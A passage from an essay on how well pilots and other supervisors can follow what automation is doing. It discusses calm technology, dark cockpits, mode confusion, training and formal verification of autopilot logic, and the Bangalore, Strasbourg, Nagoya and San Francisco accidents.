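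Automation that is barely noticed is sensible for a coffee shop, because if the air conditioning fails, the customers get hot and someone finds out. But a supervisor is there largely for the 1% of the time when the automation fails, and long periods with nothing to do prepare them poorly for it. Norman (2014) argued in *The Human Side of Automation* that the more reliable a system becomes, the more its supervisor's mind wanders. A pilot six miles up may have several minutes to work out what has happened, but the driver of a partly automated car has only a second or two. At 60 miles an hour, the car travels about 90 feet each second.

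### Calm technology and the dangling string

Weiser answered part of this objection by arguing that something can leave the centre of a person's attention without leaving it altogether. He and John Seely Brown, a colleague at PARC, called technology designed on this principle calm technology (Weiser and Brown, 1995). They admitted that their thoughts were incomplete and "perhaps even a bit confused", and published a fuller version the next year as *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*.

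Weiser and Brown use the word "periphery" for whatever people are attuned to without attending to it explicitly. A driver normally attends to the road or a passenger and not to the sound of the engine, yet notices an odd engine noise immediately, so the driver must have been following the sound in some way. Calm technology moves easily from the periphery to the centre of attention and back. Weiser and Brown give two reasons why this should be calming. People can keep track of many more things in the periphery than at the centre, and they can take control of any of them by bringing it to the centre.

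Their best-known example was eight feet of plastic string that hung from a ceiling at PARC. The artist Natalie Jeremijenko attached it to a small electric motor and wired the motor to a nearby cable of the office computer network. According to Weiser's 1994 slides, each packet of data that passed turned the motor by a tenth of a revolution. On a quiet network the string twitched every few seconds, and on a busy one it whirled and made a characteristic noise. People in many of the surrounding offices could see or hear it. It attracted attention when it was new and then faded into the background.

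Screens that show network traffic were already common, but Weiser and Brown thought they worked badly at the edge of attention because people have to read and interpret their symbols, which they don't have to do with a whirling string. Sarter and Woods made much the same complaint about cockpits.

Weiser and Brown also say that a person whose periphery is working well will be tuned in to what is happening, what has just happened and what is going to happen. That covers much of what Wiener's pilots wanted to know. So Weiser and Brown disagree with Klein and colleagues less than the phrase "barely noticed" suggests. Both sides want the supervisor to know what the machine is doing, but Weiser and Brown want this to happen without the supervisor having to ask or be told.

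They also insist that the individual, not the environment, should decide when something moves to the centre of attention. They contrast an office with a window onto the corridor with an open-plan one. Through the window, the occupant can notice a colleague looking in for a third time and decide whether to end a phone call. In an open-plan office, a person standing beside the desk demands a response. A calm autopilot would similarly offer information and let the pilot decide whether to attend to it, which is risky if the pilot doesn't know that anything needs attention.

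### What two pilots missed at the edge of attention

Weiser and Brown describe examples but report no experiments, so they leave open how reliably people notice things in the periphery. In *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit*, Norman describes a small test of this that he saw in a NASA simulator of the Boeing 727. The 727's autopilot banks the aircraft by turning the control wheel in front of each pilot. Like the dangling string, the wheel moves within the pilots' view and shows what the machine is doing without symbols.

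The simulated aircraft was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by turning the wheel further and further to the right. Norman watched this from a seat behind the pilots. Neither pilot noticed, even though a chart clipped to the wheel tipped over as the wheel turned. Light simulated turbulence kept the wheel moving slightly in both directions, which helped hide the slow drift. Norman could see the drift, but he was looking for it and had no other task.

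This was an informal session with one crew, and Norman thought the wheel's position was not a very noticeable cue. It still shows that designers can't put information at the edge of people's attention and assume they will absorb it. The odd engine noise in Weiser and Brown's example is a sudden change, whereas the wheel moved gradually. The string probably has the same weakness, since people in an office would notice if it began to whirl, but perhaps not if the traffic grew a little every day.

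Norman later suggested peripheral signals that are harder to miss. Some cars vibrate the steering wheel or the seat when they drift out of their lane. Parking sensors beep faster as the car approaches an obstacle, so the driver can judge the distance without looking at a display. An autopilot could use a similar signal to show how much further it could move the controls. As Norman warned, designers would have to choose such signals sparingly, because too many beeps would not improve a car.

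### The dark cockpit

Airliner designers save pilots' attention with the "dark cockpit" rule, under which indicator lights stay off as long as every system is in its normal state for flight. The button for a fuel pump, for example, is dark while the pump runs normally and lights up if the pump fails or someone switches it off.

The rule rests on two claims, that attention is scarce and that constant signals hide the important one. If a panel for 60 systems had a green light for each normal system, a pilot would have to find the failed one among 59 green lights. On a dark panel, the failed system has the only light. Alarms can also hide one another. Norman complained that each instrument in a modern system had its own threshold and its own buzzer or message, and that the number of these alarms, many of them unreliable, caused a good deal of trouble.

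A 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades shows how one indicator can draw attention away from another. The crew had lowered the landing gear, but the light that should have confirmed this stayed off because its bulb had burned out. While they were all absorbed in the problem, somebody bumped the control wheel, which disconnected the part of the autopilot that was holding the altitude. The cockpit recording includes the beep that signalled the change, but according to Norman nobody in the cockpit seems to have heard it. The aircraft slowly descended into the ground.

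The same bulb shows a weakness of dark panels. The landing gear lamp was lit when all was well, so the dead bulb raised a false alarm. On a dark panel, where lamps light only when there is trouble, a dead bulb looks as if nothing is wrong. The dangling string avoids this problem because it twitches every few seconds even when the network is quiet, so people in the office can tell that it still works. Anyone who recommends automation that is "barely noticed" could mean either the constant faint signal of calm technology or a dark panel that shows nothing until there is trouble.

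A dark panel also works best when each system has one normal state. An autopilot has many modes, and nearly all of them are normal at some point in a flight. If the annunciator went dark whenever the mode was normal, the pilot would not know which mode the autopilot was in.

But the dark cockpit rule can also call for more display. In the NASA climb to 5,000 feet, only a blank space on the annunciator showed that nothing was set to stop the aircraft at its selected altitude. Because that is not a normal state, a designer following the rule would have turned a light on, as Klein and colleagues would also want.

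### Norman's invisible computer

Norman asked for more feedback from autopilots in 1989 but for less visible computers in 1998, an apparent change of mind. In *The invisible computer* (1998), he called the personal computer perhaps the most frustrating technology ever and blamed much of the frustration on cramming too many functions into one box. He argued that a computer is infrastructure and should be "quiet, invisible, unobtrusive". His remedy was the information appliance, a device for a single task with the computer hidden inside it. One possible appliance, according to a review of the book in the Mail & Guardian, was a weather and traffic display that would hang on the wall like a clock.

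The two demands are compatible because Norman wanted to hide some things and show others. Someone playing a CD wants to hear music and doesn't need to think about the computer inside the player. A pilot's task includes supervising the autopilot, so the pilot needs to see its targets and how much control it has left. A cockpit designer could show these and still hide the computer's file system and memory.

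The two machines also differ in what happens when they fail. In 1989 Norman wrote that if equipment never failed and could handle every situation, it would need no human operator and therefore no feedback. A CD player comes close enough to this because its failures do the listener little harm, but an autopilot still needs a crew.

By 2014 Norman was demanding both that automation in a car inform the driver about its own state, especially when it is nearing the limits of its ability, and that it do so without needing continual attention. He added that too many signals are worse than too few. He offered no measurements for this, and it seems to conflict with the fuel leak and the runway change, in which crews suffered from having too little information. Which is worse may depend on whether the supervisor could have got the missing information from somewhere else.

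### Two meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparent" adds to the confusion because both sides use it as praise but mean different things by it. The IDEO essay describes a pen as "transparent to your intention", meaning that the writer uses it without looking at it. When Klein and colleagues remark that people readily trust simple mechanisms with a transparent design, they mean that people can see how the mechanisms work.

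A designer told to make an autopilot transparent could remove labels so that pilots barely notice it, or add labels to show what it is doing. These aims can conflict, because a pilot who stops to work out what "ALTS" implies for the next minute is thinking about the autopilot instead of the flight.

They don't always conflict, though. An airliner's map display shows the autopilot's plan as part of the flight, so a pilot can see at a glance both where the aircraft is going and what the autopilot is set to do. Weiser's background picture of the airspace follows the same principle, as does Christoffersen and Woods's demand that an agent's activity be visible in relation to the process it controls. The short labels on the mode annunciator follow it much less closely.

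### Seams

In 1991 Weiser wrote of integrating computers "seamlessly" into the world. By 1994 he had put "seamless" on a list of misleading concepts. In slides from that year he asked whether a seamless building would be one where people never noticed moving from one place to another. He wrote that it is easy to make everything the same but hard to let everything be itself alongside other things. He wanted "seamful systems, with beautiful seams".

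A seam here is a place where one system, or one condition of a system, meets another. Seamful design makes seams noticeable so that people can allow for them. Weiser is best known for recommending invisibility, but here he criticizes it, and the slides contain some practical examples. PARC was building handheld computers whose wireless connection sped up or slowed down as people moved around, and Weiser asked how much of this to hide from users. The computer could show the connection speed in each application or on a separate panel, or let users infer it from how well things worked.

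Batteries raised the same question. Weiser considered colouring every on-screen button by how much power pressing it would use, and wondered whether users would tolerate this. He described the problem as keeping the user "in the loop", the phrase that researchers used about pilots. The colours would let the user see what the machine can still do, one of the six things that Klein and colleagues want agents to show.

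An autopilot's behavior changes, or is about to change, when it switches modes or nears the limit of what it can correct. In the NASA climb, the vertical speed wheel's function changed when the altitude capture began, but the wheel felt the same. If it had become stiffer during a capture, the captain might have felt the change without reading a label.

Designers could not mark every mode change with a bump. Even the ordinary descent to 6,000 feet involves several changes, and a pilot who felt a bump at each would soon learn to ignore the bumps. Someone has to decide which changes matter enough to mark, and this gets harder as the number of modes grows.

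## The case for simpler logic and better training instead of more display

Marking the changes that matter gets harder as an autopilot gains modes, so it may be better to reduce the number of modes or teach pilots the ones they have. Many people in the industry held one or both of these views in the 1990s. The views had a good basis, because in most of the troubling cases the autopilot was working as designed.

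### "Trouble free aircraft"

According to FlightGlobal, manufacturers automated the cockpit to lighten pilots' workload, make flying more accurate and let wide-bodied airliners operate without a flight engineer, the third crew member who managed the aircraft's systems. Woods and Sarter, among the best-known critics of cockpit automation, accept that it brought economic and safety benefits. Accident rates fell as automated airliners replaced older ones.

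A manufacturer could reasonably conclude from this record that the machines were sound and that the remaining trouble came from crews misusing them. La Burthe of Airbus took this position in 1997. Woods and Sarter quote La Burthe writing of "clear misuse of automation" that had "contributed to crashes of trouble free aircraft", and objecting to human-factors specialists who spoke against automation "per se".

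Other designers told Woods and Sarter that a system was logical to them and that some people just didn't understand it. Some said they had only supplied what the customer asked for, or had wanted to go further but had to stay compatible with an earlier design. Woods and Sarter paraphrased these remarks to argue against them, so the designers' actual words may have been less dismissive.

We can't tell from a falling accident rate whether pilots could follow the autopilot's modes, because newer airliners also have more reliable engines and better warnings of high ground.

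The automation also did not always work as designed. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) cites a review of 184 incident reports from 1990 to 1994 in which the automation surprised the crew. Of these reports, 34% described a failure, such as faulty hardware or a discrepancy in the database. Mistakes in entering the flight plan appeared in 46%, a mode change that the crew did not detect or anticipate in 20%, and insufficient knowledge of the system in 18%. Some reports fell into more than one category.

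So the designers were right about most cases. But the same figures give reason to doubt that training will solve the problem, since fewer than one report in five resulted from a gap in knowledge. The true share may be higher, because pilots can't report a gap they don't know they have.

Woods and Sarter's main reply to the manufacturers is that a mode error requires both a pilot who loses track of the mode and a machine that gives the same input a different meaning in each mode. They think blaming "designer error" would be as unhelpful as blaming "pilot error".

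### Boeing's "simple but complete" mental model

Boeing accepted that many pilots misunderstood its automation, and set out to have them taught better. Mumaw (2000) described the company's programme in *What's it doing now?*, a talk at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. Pilots were generally skilled with the basic features, but they knew only a limited set of procedures and had no framework for predicting what the system would do in a new situation. They were weakest on the vertical path, on choosing a mode for the task and on knowing where mistakes were likely.

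Mumaw thought courses for new glass-cockpit pilots concentrated on how to operate the automation and spent too little time on why a mode existed or when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. This was difficult because the aircraft gave them little feedback, nobody was there to teach them, and the system was so complex that it could seem inconsistent.

Boeing aimed to give pilots a "simple but complete" mental model through a set of linked explanations, which it planned for the 757 and 767. A pilot might start with a task, such as beginning a descent early, and read about the choices and likely pitfalls. A link would then lead to a description of a mode that could do the job, covering why it exists, how it works, what it is good for and how it can lead a pilot into error. Further links would lead to general ideas, such as how the computer constructs a descent path.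 Boeing was supplying training material and left the courses to the airlines.

Mumaw also considered new displays important but expected them to take longer. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a better cockpit introduced on an entirely new model would reach few pilots for years, whereas training could start at once. When Mumaw spoke, Boeing had not yet tested whether its training material improved pilots' performance.

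### What training has achieved

Feary and colleagues had already tested mode training in a simulator of the MD-11 airliner. One group of airline pilots trained on the logic of the vertical guidance and then flew a complete simulated flight. A second group had the same training but flew with a redesigned mode annunciator, whose labels described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming control modes. The training improved pilots' performance, and adding the new display improved it further.

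No group had the new display without the training, so we can't tell from the trial whether the labels would have helped untrained pilots. But if training had taught the pilots everything they needed, adding the display would not have helped them.

*Autopilot Tutor* describes a more thorough course, which Sherry, Feary and colleagues derived from the autopilot's actual software so that the training would be accurate even for rare cases. They describe each behaviour of the autopilot by the sources of its altitude, speed and vertical speed targets and by its methods of controlling thrust and pitch. The options they list for these five features give 324 combinations (3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), although the software permits only some of them. The trainee uses a simulated control panel to carry out instructions from a simulated air traffic controller and gets immediate correction.

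At first the tutor labels each knob and wheel with what it would do at that moment, so the label on the vertical speed wheel is different during an altitude capture. As the trainee improves, the tutor gradually removes the labels, because the real cockpit doesn't have them.

A pilot might reasonably ask why the training aid should have a better display than the aircraft. Sherry and colleagues planned an experiment to compare the tutor with ordinary manuals, but *Autopilot Tutor* reports no results from it.

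Pilots' explanations give some idea of how well ordinary training works. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots short descriptions of surprising events and asked what had caused them. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. In one scenario, a controller issues a new, lower altitude just as the autopilot begins to capture the old one. The pilot dials in the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and doesn't level off.

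Of the pilots who received this scenario, 49% gave only acceptable explanations. The figure rose to 83% when the aircraft overshot the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, which can happen in much the same way when a pilot flies by hand. Only 29% could explain why the aircraft failed to join the approach after a change of runway, and 21% could explain why a programmed descent missed its altitude limits. Both of these failures resulted from calculations that the flight management computer did not show the crew.

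Pilots' performance was not clearly related to their flying experience, their experience with automation or where they had learned about it. This seems to conflict with the survey by Hutchins and colleagues, in which pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises. Both results could be right if practice teaches pilots what the autopilot usually does but not why. They would then be surprised less often but still be unable to explain the surprises they had.

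Mauro and colleagues recommend deeper training, so that pilots know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. They are less hopeful about simplification. They say the interface might be improved, but the automation has to be complex because it flies in a complex environment with little help from the pilot.

### Why modes are hard to remove

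Woods and Sarter are more hopeful about simplifying the logic, and consider indirect mode changes among the most important things to simplify. They want modes to interact in simpler ways and to change in ways that better match what pilots expect.

Airlines already simplify how their pilots use the autopilot. AeroSafety World describes policies that forbid pilots to use some modes or require them to use others. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. Such policies reduce what a crew must learn for routine flying, but they can't stop the autopilot from entering a mode by itself, so a pilot may encounter one that the airline never taught.

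Removing a mode from the aircraft is harder. According to Woods and Sarter, the system becomes complicated without anyone deciding that it should, as manufacturers add features and options, often to satisfy different customers. Airlines use the modes differently and disagree about which ones are basic. Modes that do the same job even have different names on different aircraft. To agree on a smaller set, manufacturers and airlines in many countries would have to cooperate on something they compete over.

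The benefits of an autopilot mode are easier to see than its drawbacks. An airline that uses the mode every day would notice if it were removed. Pilots at other airlines have one more mode to learn, and they may notice the drawbacks only when the autopilot occasionally surprises them.

### When a display shows enough

Before removing a mode or adding a label, a designer needs to know where the present system will confuse people. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for finding these places, and *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses a closely related one. Both methods describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Some events are actions by the pilot, such as pressing a button, and others happen without any pilot action, such as nearing an altitude.

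The display can then be treated as a mapping from each state to what the pilot sees. Several states may look the same, which is harmless if the pilot never needs to tell them apart. Write show(s) for what the display shows in state s, and class(s) for what the pilot needs to know about that state. Write after(s, e) for the state that the machine reaches from s after a sequence of events e, which may be empty. The display is adequate if, for any two states s and t and every sequence e:

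if show(s) = show(t), then class(after(s, e)) = class(after(t, e))

In other words, states that look alike must also respond alike, in every way that matters to the pilot.

The climb to 5,000 feet is a good test. NASA's Everett Palmer described it in his 1995 paper "Oops, it didn't arm". It was one of five altitude deviations in a study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulator missions. A simplified version of the logic has four states, and the pilot needs to know whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude.

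| State | Active label | Armed label | Will the aircraft stop at the selected altitude? | Effect of turning the vertical speed wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb with capture armed | Vertical speed or airspeed | Altitude | Yes | Changes the climb, which still stops at the selected altitude |
| Capture in progress | Altitude capture | Blank | Yes | Cancels the capture and starts a climb with no limit |
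| Climb with no capture | Vertical speed or airspeed | Blank | No | Changes the climb, which still has no limit |
| Altitude hold | Altitude hold | Blank | Already level | Starts a climb with no limit |

The annunciator passes the test, because every state has a different pair of labels. A pilot who read both labels and knew the table could always work out what the wheel would do.

A pilot who relied on only part of the display could not tell whether the aircraft would level off. The armed label is blank both during a capture, when the aircraft will level off, and during a climb with no capture, when it will not. New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* mentions a light that came on as the aircraft neared its target altitude and stayed on as it flew past. That light also looked the same in both states.

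The simpler mental model that Rushby and colleagues describe merges the first two rows of the table in the same way. This seems safe because the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude in both cases, but the difference between them matters when someone turns the wheel.

A few seconds earlier, at about 4,000 feet, the captain had made a similar change without trouble, pressing a button that switched the autopilot from holding a vertical speed to holding an airspeed. The altitude capture was still armed, so the switch changed only how the aircraft climbed. Three seconds later the capture began, and the captain's next adjustment cancelled it.

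A pilot can read every label on some annunciators and still not know what the autopilot will do. Sherry and colleagues describe an autopilot that showed the same two labels, "THRUST" and "VS", whether it was going to capture the assigned altitude or fly away from it. Pilots had to look elsewhere on their displays to tell which it would do, and one purpose of the tutor was to teach them how.

### Repairing the altitude capture

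Rushby used a program called Murphi to compare the autopilot's logic with the pilot's simplified model. Murphi tries every possible sequence of events and reports any in which the two differ about whether a capture is on. In 0.24 seconds it found the sequence that had surprised the captain, in which the pilot arms the capture and then selects vertical speed as the aircraft approaches the altitude. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, also used the program to analyse an automation surprise.

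Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, had already examined the case by hand with Palmer. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude. Turning the wheel would then change the climb without removing the altitude limit.

When Rushby tested this repair, the program found a new surprise. Suppose a pilot who is climbing to 5,000 feet presses the altitude hold button to pause at 3,000. The repaired logic would disarm the capture, but the pilot would think it was still armed. When the pilot resumed the climb, the aircraft would continue past 5,000 feet, where the pilot expected it to stop.

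Rushby therefore changed the hold button so that it only suspended the capture. The program then found a problem with the button that arms the capture. Pressing it again before the capture began would cancel the capture, as the pilot expected, but once the capture had begun, pressing it again would disarm the mode and the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during a capture, and the program found no more disagreements.

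Rushby chose this last repair for its simplicity and admits that the best solution isn't obvious. A pilot might want that button to work during a capture. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their own repair could conflict with other goals, or make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between modes. If the capture stays armed near the selected altitude, it may take over again as soon as the pilot turns the wheel. A pilot who wanted to climb past that altitude could then find that the wheel seemed to do nothing.

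Rushby then tested a display. The simulated pilot now sometimes misremembered whether the capture was on, which produced many errors. Rushby added a light that came on whenever the capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise. The autopilot still needed the earlier repair, which made it ignore the arming button during a capture.

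The armed label on the real annunciator was already very similar to this light. But in the original logic, the label went blank as soon as the capture began, even though the aircraft was still going to level off. In the repaired logic, it would stay on until the aircraft reached the altitude. Simplifying the logic would therefore have made the existing display easier to understand without adding any labels.

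Training could have helped the captain too, though it probably would not have prevented the mistake. A captain who knew that the wheel can cancel a capture might have checked the armed label afterwards, while there was still time to level off. A better display would also have helped only if the captain looked at it and reacted. The change in logic would have kept the 5,000-foot limit in place without any reaction from the captain, so it looks like the best remedy in this case.

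The method can cover more of what a pilot and an autopilot might do together than simulator trials, which can test only a small fraction of it. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews how researchers have since applied formal checking to many other interactions between people and machines. Rushby also suggests using the method to measure complexity. If even the simplest mental model that can track a machine's behaviour needs many states, the machine may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. Boeing could have used such a measure to find out whether a model of its automation could be both simple and complete.

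But the method checks only the model that someone gives it. Rushby did not know whether the logic in the example matched the real autopilot, and the final version had just seven states. The analysis also does not test whether a pilot will recall the right mental model or have attention to spare for the display. Murphi's simulated pilot checks the light before every action, which real pilots may not do.

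### What training and simpler logic leave to the display

Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they wanted pilots to have more chances to explore how the system worked, but had to rely on "recipe training", which teaches fixed procedures for expected situations. Mauro and colleagues make the same complaint, since a pilot who knows only the recipes has little guidance when a situation matches none of them. No course could cover every combination of modes, targets and controllers' instructions.

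Better teaching methods won't necessarily lead to better-trained pilots either. Woods and Sarter found that competition pushed airlines to use any improvement to shorten their courses, so that pilots reached the same standard in less time. Each new level of automation also gave pilots more to learn, because they had to manage the machine and deal with its anomalies, although airlines tended to expect automation to reduce the cost of training.

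Simpler logic gives pilots less to learn, but they still have to know which of the remaining states the machine is in. Even after all the repairs, Rushby's autopilot kept surprising the forgetful pilot until the light was added. Woods and Sarter treat the two remedies as a trade-off, since better feedback can make up for greater complexity. A modest display could be enough for an autopilot with few modes, but an autopilot with 25 needs a very good display, and adding modes without improving the display makes mode errors more likely.

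Two decades after presenting Boeing's training programme, Mumaw proposed a new display in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021). Several redesigned interfaces had by then reduced pilots' confusion and errors, yet the cockpits of the newest airliners had changed little. Mumaw attributes this to economics. Manufacturers wanted to keep common type ratings, which let pilots move between versions of an aircraft without qualifying from scratch, and to avoid extra training costs and the risk of trouble certifying a new design. The proposed display is an extra screen for existing cockpits, with simple graphics showing what the autopilot is doing and will do next. Airlines could install it without waiting for manufacturers to agree on simpler modes.

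## Accidents and experiments in which the autopilot was not doing what the crew believed

An airline deciding whether to pay for an extra cockpit screen might reasonably ask whether hidden modes and targets cause crashes or merely annoy pilots. Surveys can't show which, but investigations of four crashes between 1990 and 2013 provide more direct evidence. In all four, the automation did something the crew did not expect, though the misunderstanding seems to have mattered more in some than in others. Investigators can't rerun a crash with a different crew, but two simulator experiments show what other pilots do in much the same position.

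### Bangalore, 1990

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in good weather, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The pilots were controlling the descent by hand and leaving the engines to the autothrottle, which they expected to hold the approach speed.

The autothrottle had set the engines to idle. According to the Indian court of inquiry, the most likely reason was that one pilot wanted a descent of 700 feet per minute and the other turned the neighbouring knob by mistake, setting an altitude of 700 feet. Bangalore's airport is nearly 3,000 feet above sea level, so this target was far below the ground. The automation switched to a descent mode in which the engines idle and the elevator controls the speed. But the pilot was moving the elevator by hand to stay on the normal path to the runway. That meant raising the nose, and the aircraft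 slowed down.

The mode annunciator showed the idle descent, and one pilot remarked on it shortly before the crash. The crew then tried to make the autothrottle hold the speed again by switching off the flight directors, which draw steering guidance on each pilot's display. This works only if both are off, but one stayed on.

The court found that the accident happened mainly because the pilots, who knew which mode they were in, did not push the throttles forward in time. India grounded its A320s for several months.

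This makes Bangalore an awkward example of a hidden mode. The pilots probably missed the mode change when it happened, but when they found out about it, they didn't understand soon enough what it meant. Even after reading the label correctly, they had to work out for themselves that nobody was controlling the speed.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg in zero visibility flew into a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, investigators concluded from the cockpit recording that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees.

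Pilots of the A320 used the same knob and small window on the control panel to set either an angle, in degrees, or a vertical speed, in feet per minute. A push-button switched between the two. The window showed a descent of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", with the last two zeros left off. A short label near the number showed which mode was active.

The two commands are related by simple trigonometry:

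descent rate = speed over the ground × tan(descent angle)

At 137 knots an aircraft travels about 13,900 feet over the ground each minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so descending at that angle takes it down 800 feet per minute, the rate the published approach called for. The same two digits, read as a vertical speed, give a descent four times as fast.

According to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), part of the official French report, the autopilot was almost certainly in its vertical-speed setting, and the aircraft settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. It left 5,000 feet and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point, by the figures in RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

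Both pilots had plenty of evidence that they were going down too fast. The vertical speed was far too high, the nose was unusually low and the airspeed was rising. About 30 seconds into the descent, and about 15 seconds before the crash, the captain said something about needing to watch it. At almost the same moment the co-pilot remarked that they were nearly lined up with the runway.

The Commission of Investigation never established why the aircraft descended so fast. *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel had failed. The commission couldn't rule out a failure, because a panel that corrupted the pilot's setting was found some months after the crash. The best-known case of mode confusion in aviation is therefore a strong hypothesis, though some retellings treat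 it as established fact.

Whatever started the descent, the aircraft would not have crashed if the crew had noticed it. The commission gave several reasons why they didn't. The pilots had planned a different approach and changed their minds late. The controller's directions then left them to the side of the approach path, so they had to line up, configure the aircraft for landing and start down all at once. They concentrated on steering left and right and relied on the autopilot for the vertical path. They also skipped many of the required call-outs, in which one pilot reads values aloud for the other to check.

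The Commission of Investigation also criticized the cockpit in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993). The pilots had a map that showed their position over the ground at a glance, but nothing comparable for their height. The mode labels were small, and a pilot had to look straight at them and decode them. The commission thought a crew who glanced at the display could misread it and see nothing to correct the mistake.

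When European regulators certified the A320, they required it to indicate the active mode and every mode the pilot had armed, and they did not accept a button's position as an indication. The display criticized here had labels that met this rule. The Strasbourg crash suggests that the rule was too weak, because it required the information to be present but did not address how likely a busy crew was to notice it.

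Within a month of the crash, the French authorities warned A320 operators that pilots could confuse the two modes. The Commission of Investigation approved this step in its *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). A later retrofit added the missing zeros, so a descent of 3,300 feet per minute reads "-3300". The commission had also recommended showing the target angle or rate on each pilot's main display, where pilots were supposed to check the result of what they had dialled in.

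### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 stalled and hit the ground just short of the runway at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had been flying a normal approach by hand, with the autothrottle on, and both pilots expected to land.

According to David Learmount's report in Flight International on the flight recorder data, the crew unintentionally activated the go-around mode, which abandons a landing by adding power and raising the nose. They pulled the throttles back but then engaged the autopilot, which followed the go-around command and raised the nose further. The pilots pushed hard on the control column to lower it.

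In go-around mode, unlike any other mode, a hard push did not disconnect the autopilot, so the pilots were using the elevator to lower the nose while the autopilot gradually turned the whole horizontal tail surface, the stabiliser, to raise it. When they finally disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed where it was, and the elevator could not overcome it. Automatic stall protection then added power, which raised the nose further, to 52 degrees, and the aircraft became too slow to keep flying.

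The displays showed the go-around mode. In the cockpit recording in the official Japanese report, the captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the go-around lever, and later that he is using the go-around mode. Learmount had inferred from the crew's actions that they hadn't realized the mode was active. As at Bangalore, the crew knew the mode's name but not its consequences. The important one here was that pushing on the column would not disconnect the autopilot, and nothing in the label showed this.

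The rule behind this behaviour was meant to stop pilots from disconnecting the autopilot by accident. European regulators were thinking of automatic landings in very thick fog, when a crew might abandon the landing at the last moment with their hands off the controls. On aircraft for which they led the certification, US regulators had allowed pilots to override the autopilot by force.

Japan's investigators listed a long chain of causes, including that the crew kept pushing against the autopilot and that there was no direct warning that the stabiliser had moved so far. Airbus had offered a modification that let force on the column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft. The European authorities dropped their requirement in March 1996 because of the accident.

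Learmount thinks the crash would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilots pushed on the column. That seems right, and is a point in favour of simpler logic. A consistent response to force would have protected a crew who misunderstood the mode, whereas with a better label they would still have had to learn an exception while struggling with the aircraft.

### San Francisco, 2013

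On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aviation website Avi-Go notes in its account of automation surprises that the crew had expected the autothrottle to maintain a safe airspeed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board worked out why the autothrottle didn't hold the target speed. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected a mode that would normally have brought it down faster. But the crew had already set the altitude panel to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that leaves the throttles where the pilot put them. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about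 103.

The annunciator showed "HOLD". The label is accurate, because the throttles hold their position, but a pilot who expects the automation to hold the speed could easily read it as confirmation that it is doing so.

The Board blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, unintentionally switching off the speed control, failing to monitor the airspeed and going around too late. It also found that a mode error was more likely because the automation was complex and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described it inadequately, and that fatigue had probably worsened the crew's performance. Its recommendations included better explanations of the autothrottle in manuals and training, and work on a warning for aircraft getting too slow and too low.

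As at Bangalore, a pilot was holding the path by hand while the engines sat at idle, and the crew were counting on the automation to control the speed. Both crews could have seen the trouble without understanding the mode, because the airspeed was on the display in front of them. Their mistake about the mode evidently contributed to the accidents by making them check the airspeed less.

### Putting other pilots in the same position

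Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether a better crew would have caught the Strasbourg descent, using 12 airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pilots averaged 9,800 flying hours. None had flown the A320, so the researchers briefed them on its modes and let them practise.

Each pilot flew a series of approaches in poor visibility, calling out settings for an experimenter to enter. The pilots thought the study was about when they would see the runway. On the fourth approach, the experimenter engaged the vertical-speed mode instead of the angle mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,200 feet per minute rather than at 3.2 degrees. The main display showed that the vertical-speed mode was engaged, the panel showed "-32", and both the main display and a transparent screen in the pilot's forward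 view showed the steep path.

One pilot noticed at once and asked for the correct mode. Another took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet. Six acted only after losing about 2,800 feet, roughly 500 feet above the simulated ground, which would have been too late at Strasbourg. The remaining four never acted, and their aircraft hit the ground. Pilots with more flying hours did no better than those with fewer.

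All 12 pilots were confused and worried by the increasing descent rate and speed. Some asked for the speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which shows that they still thought they were in the angle mode. They used up the time trying to correct the aircraft's behaviour while mistaken about what was causing it.

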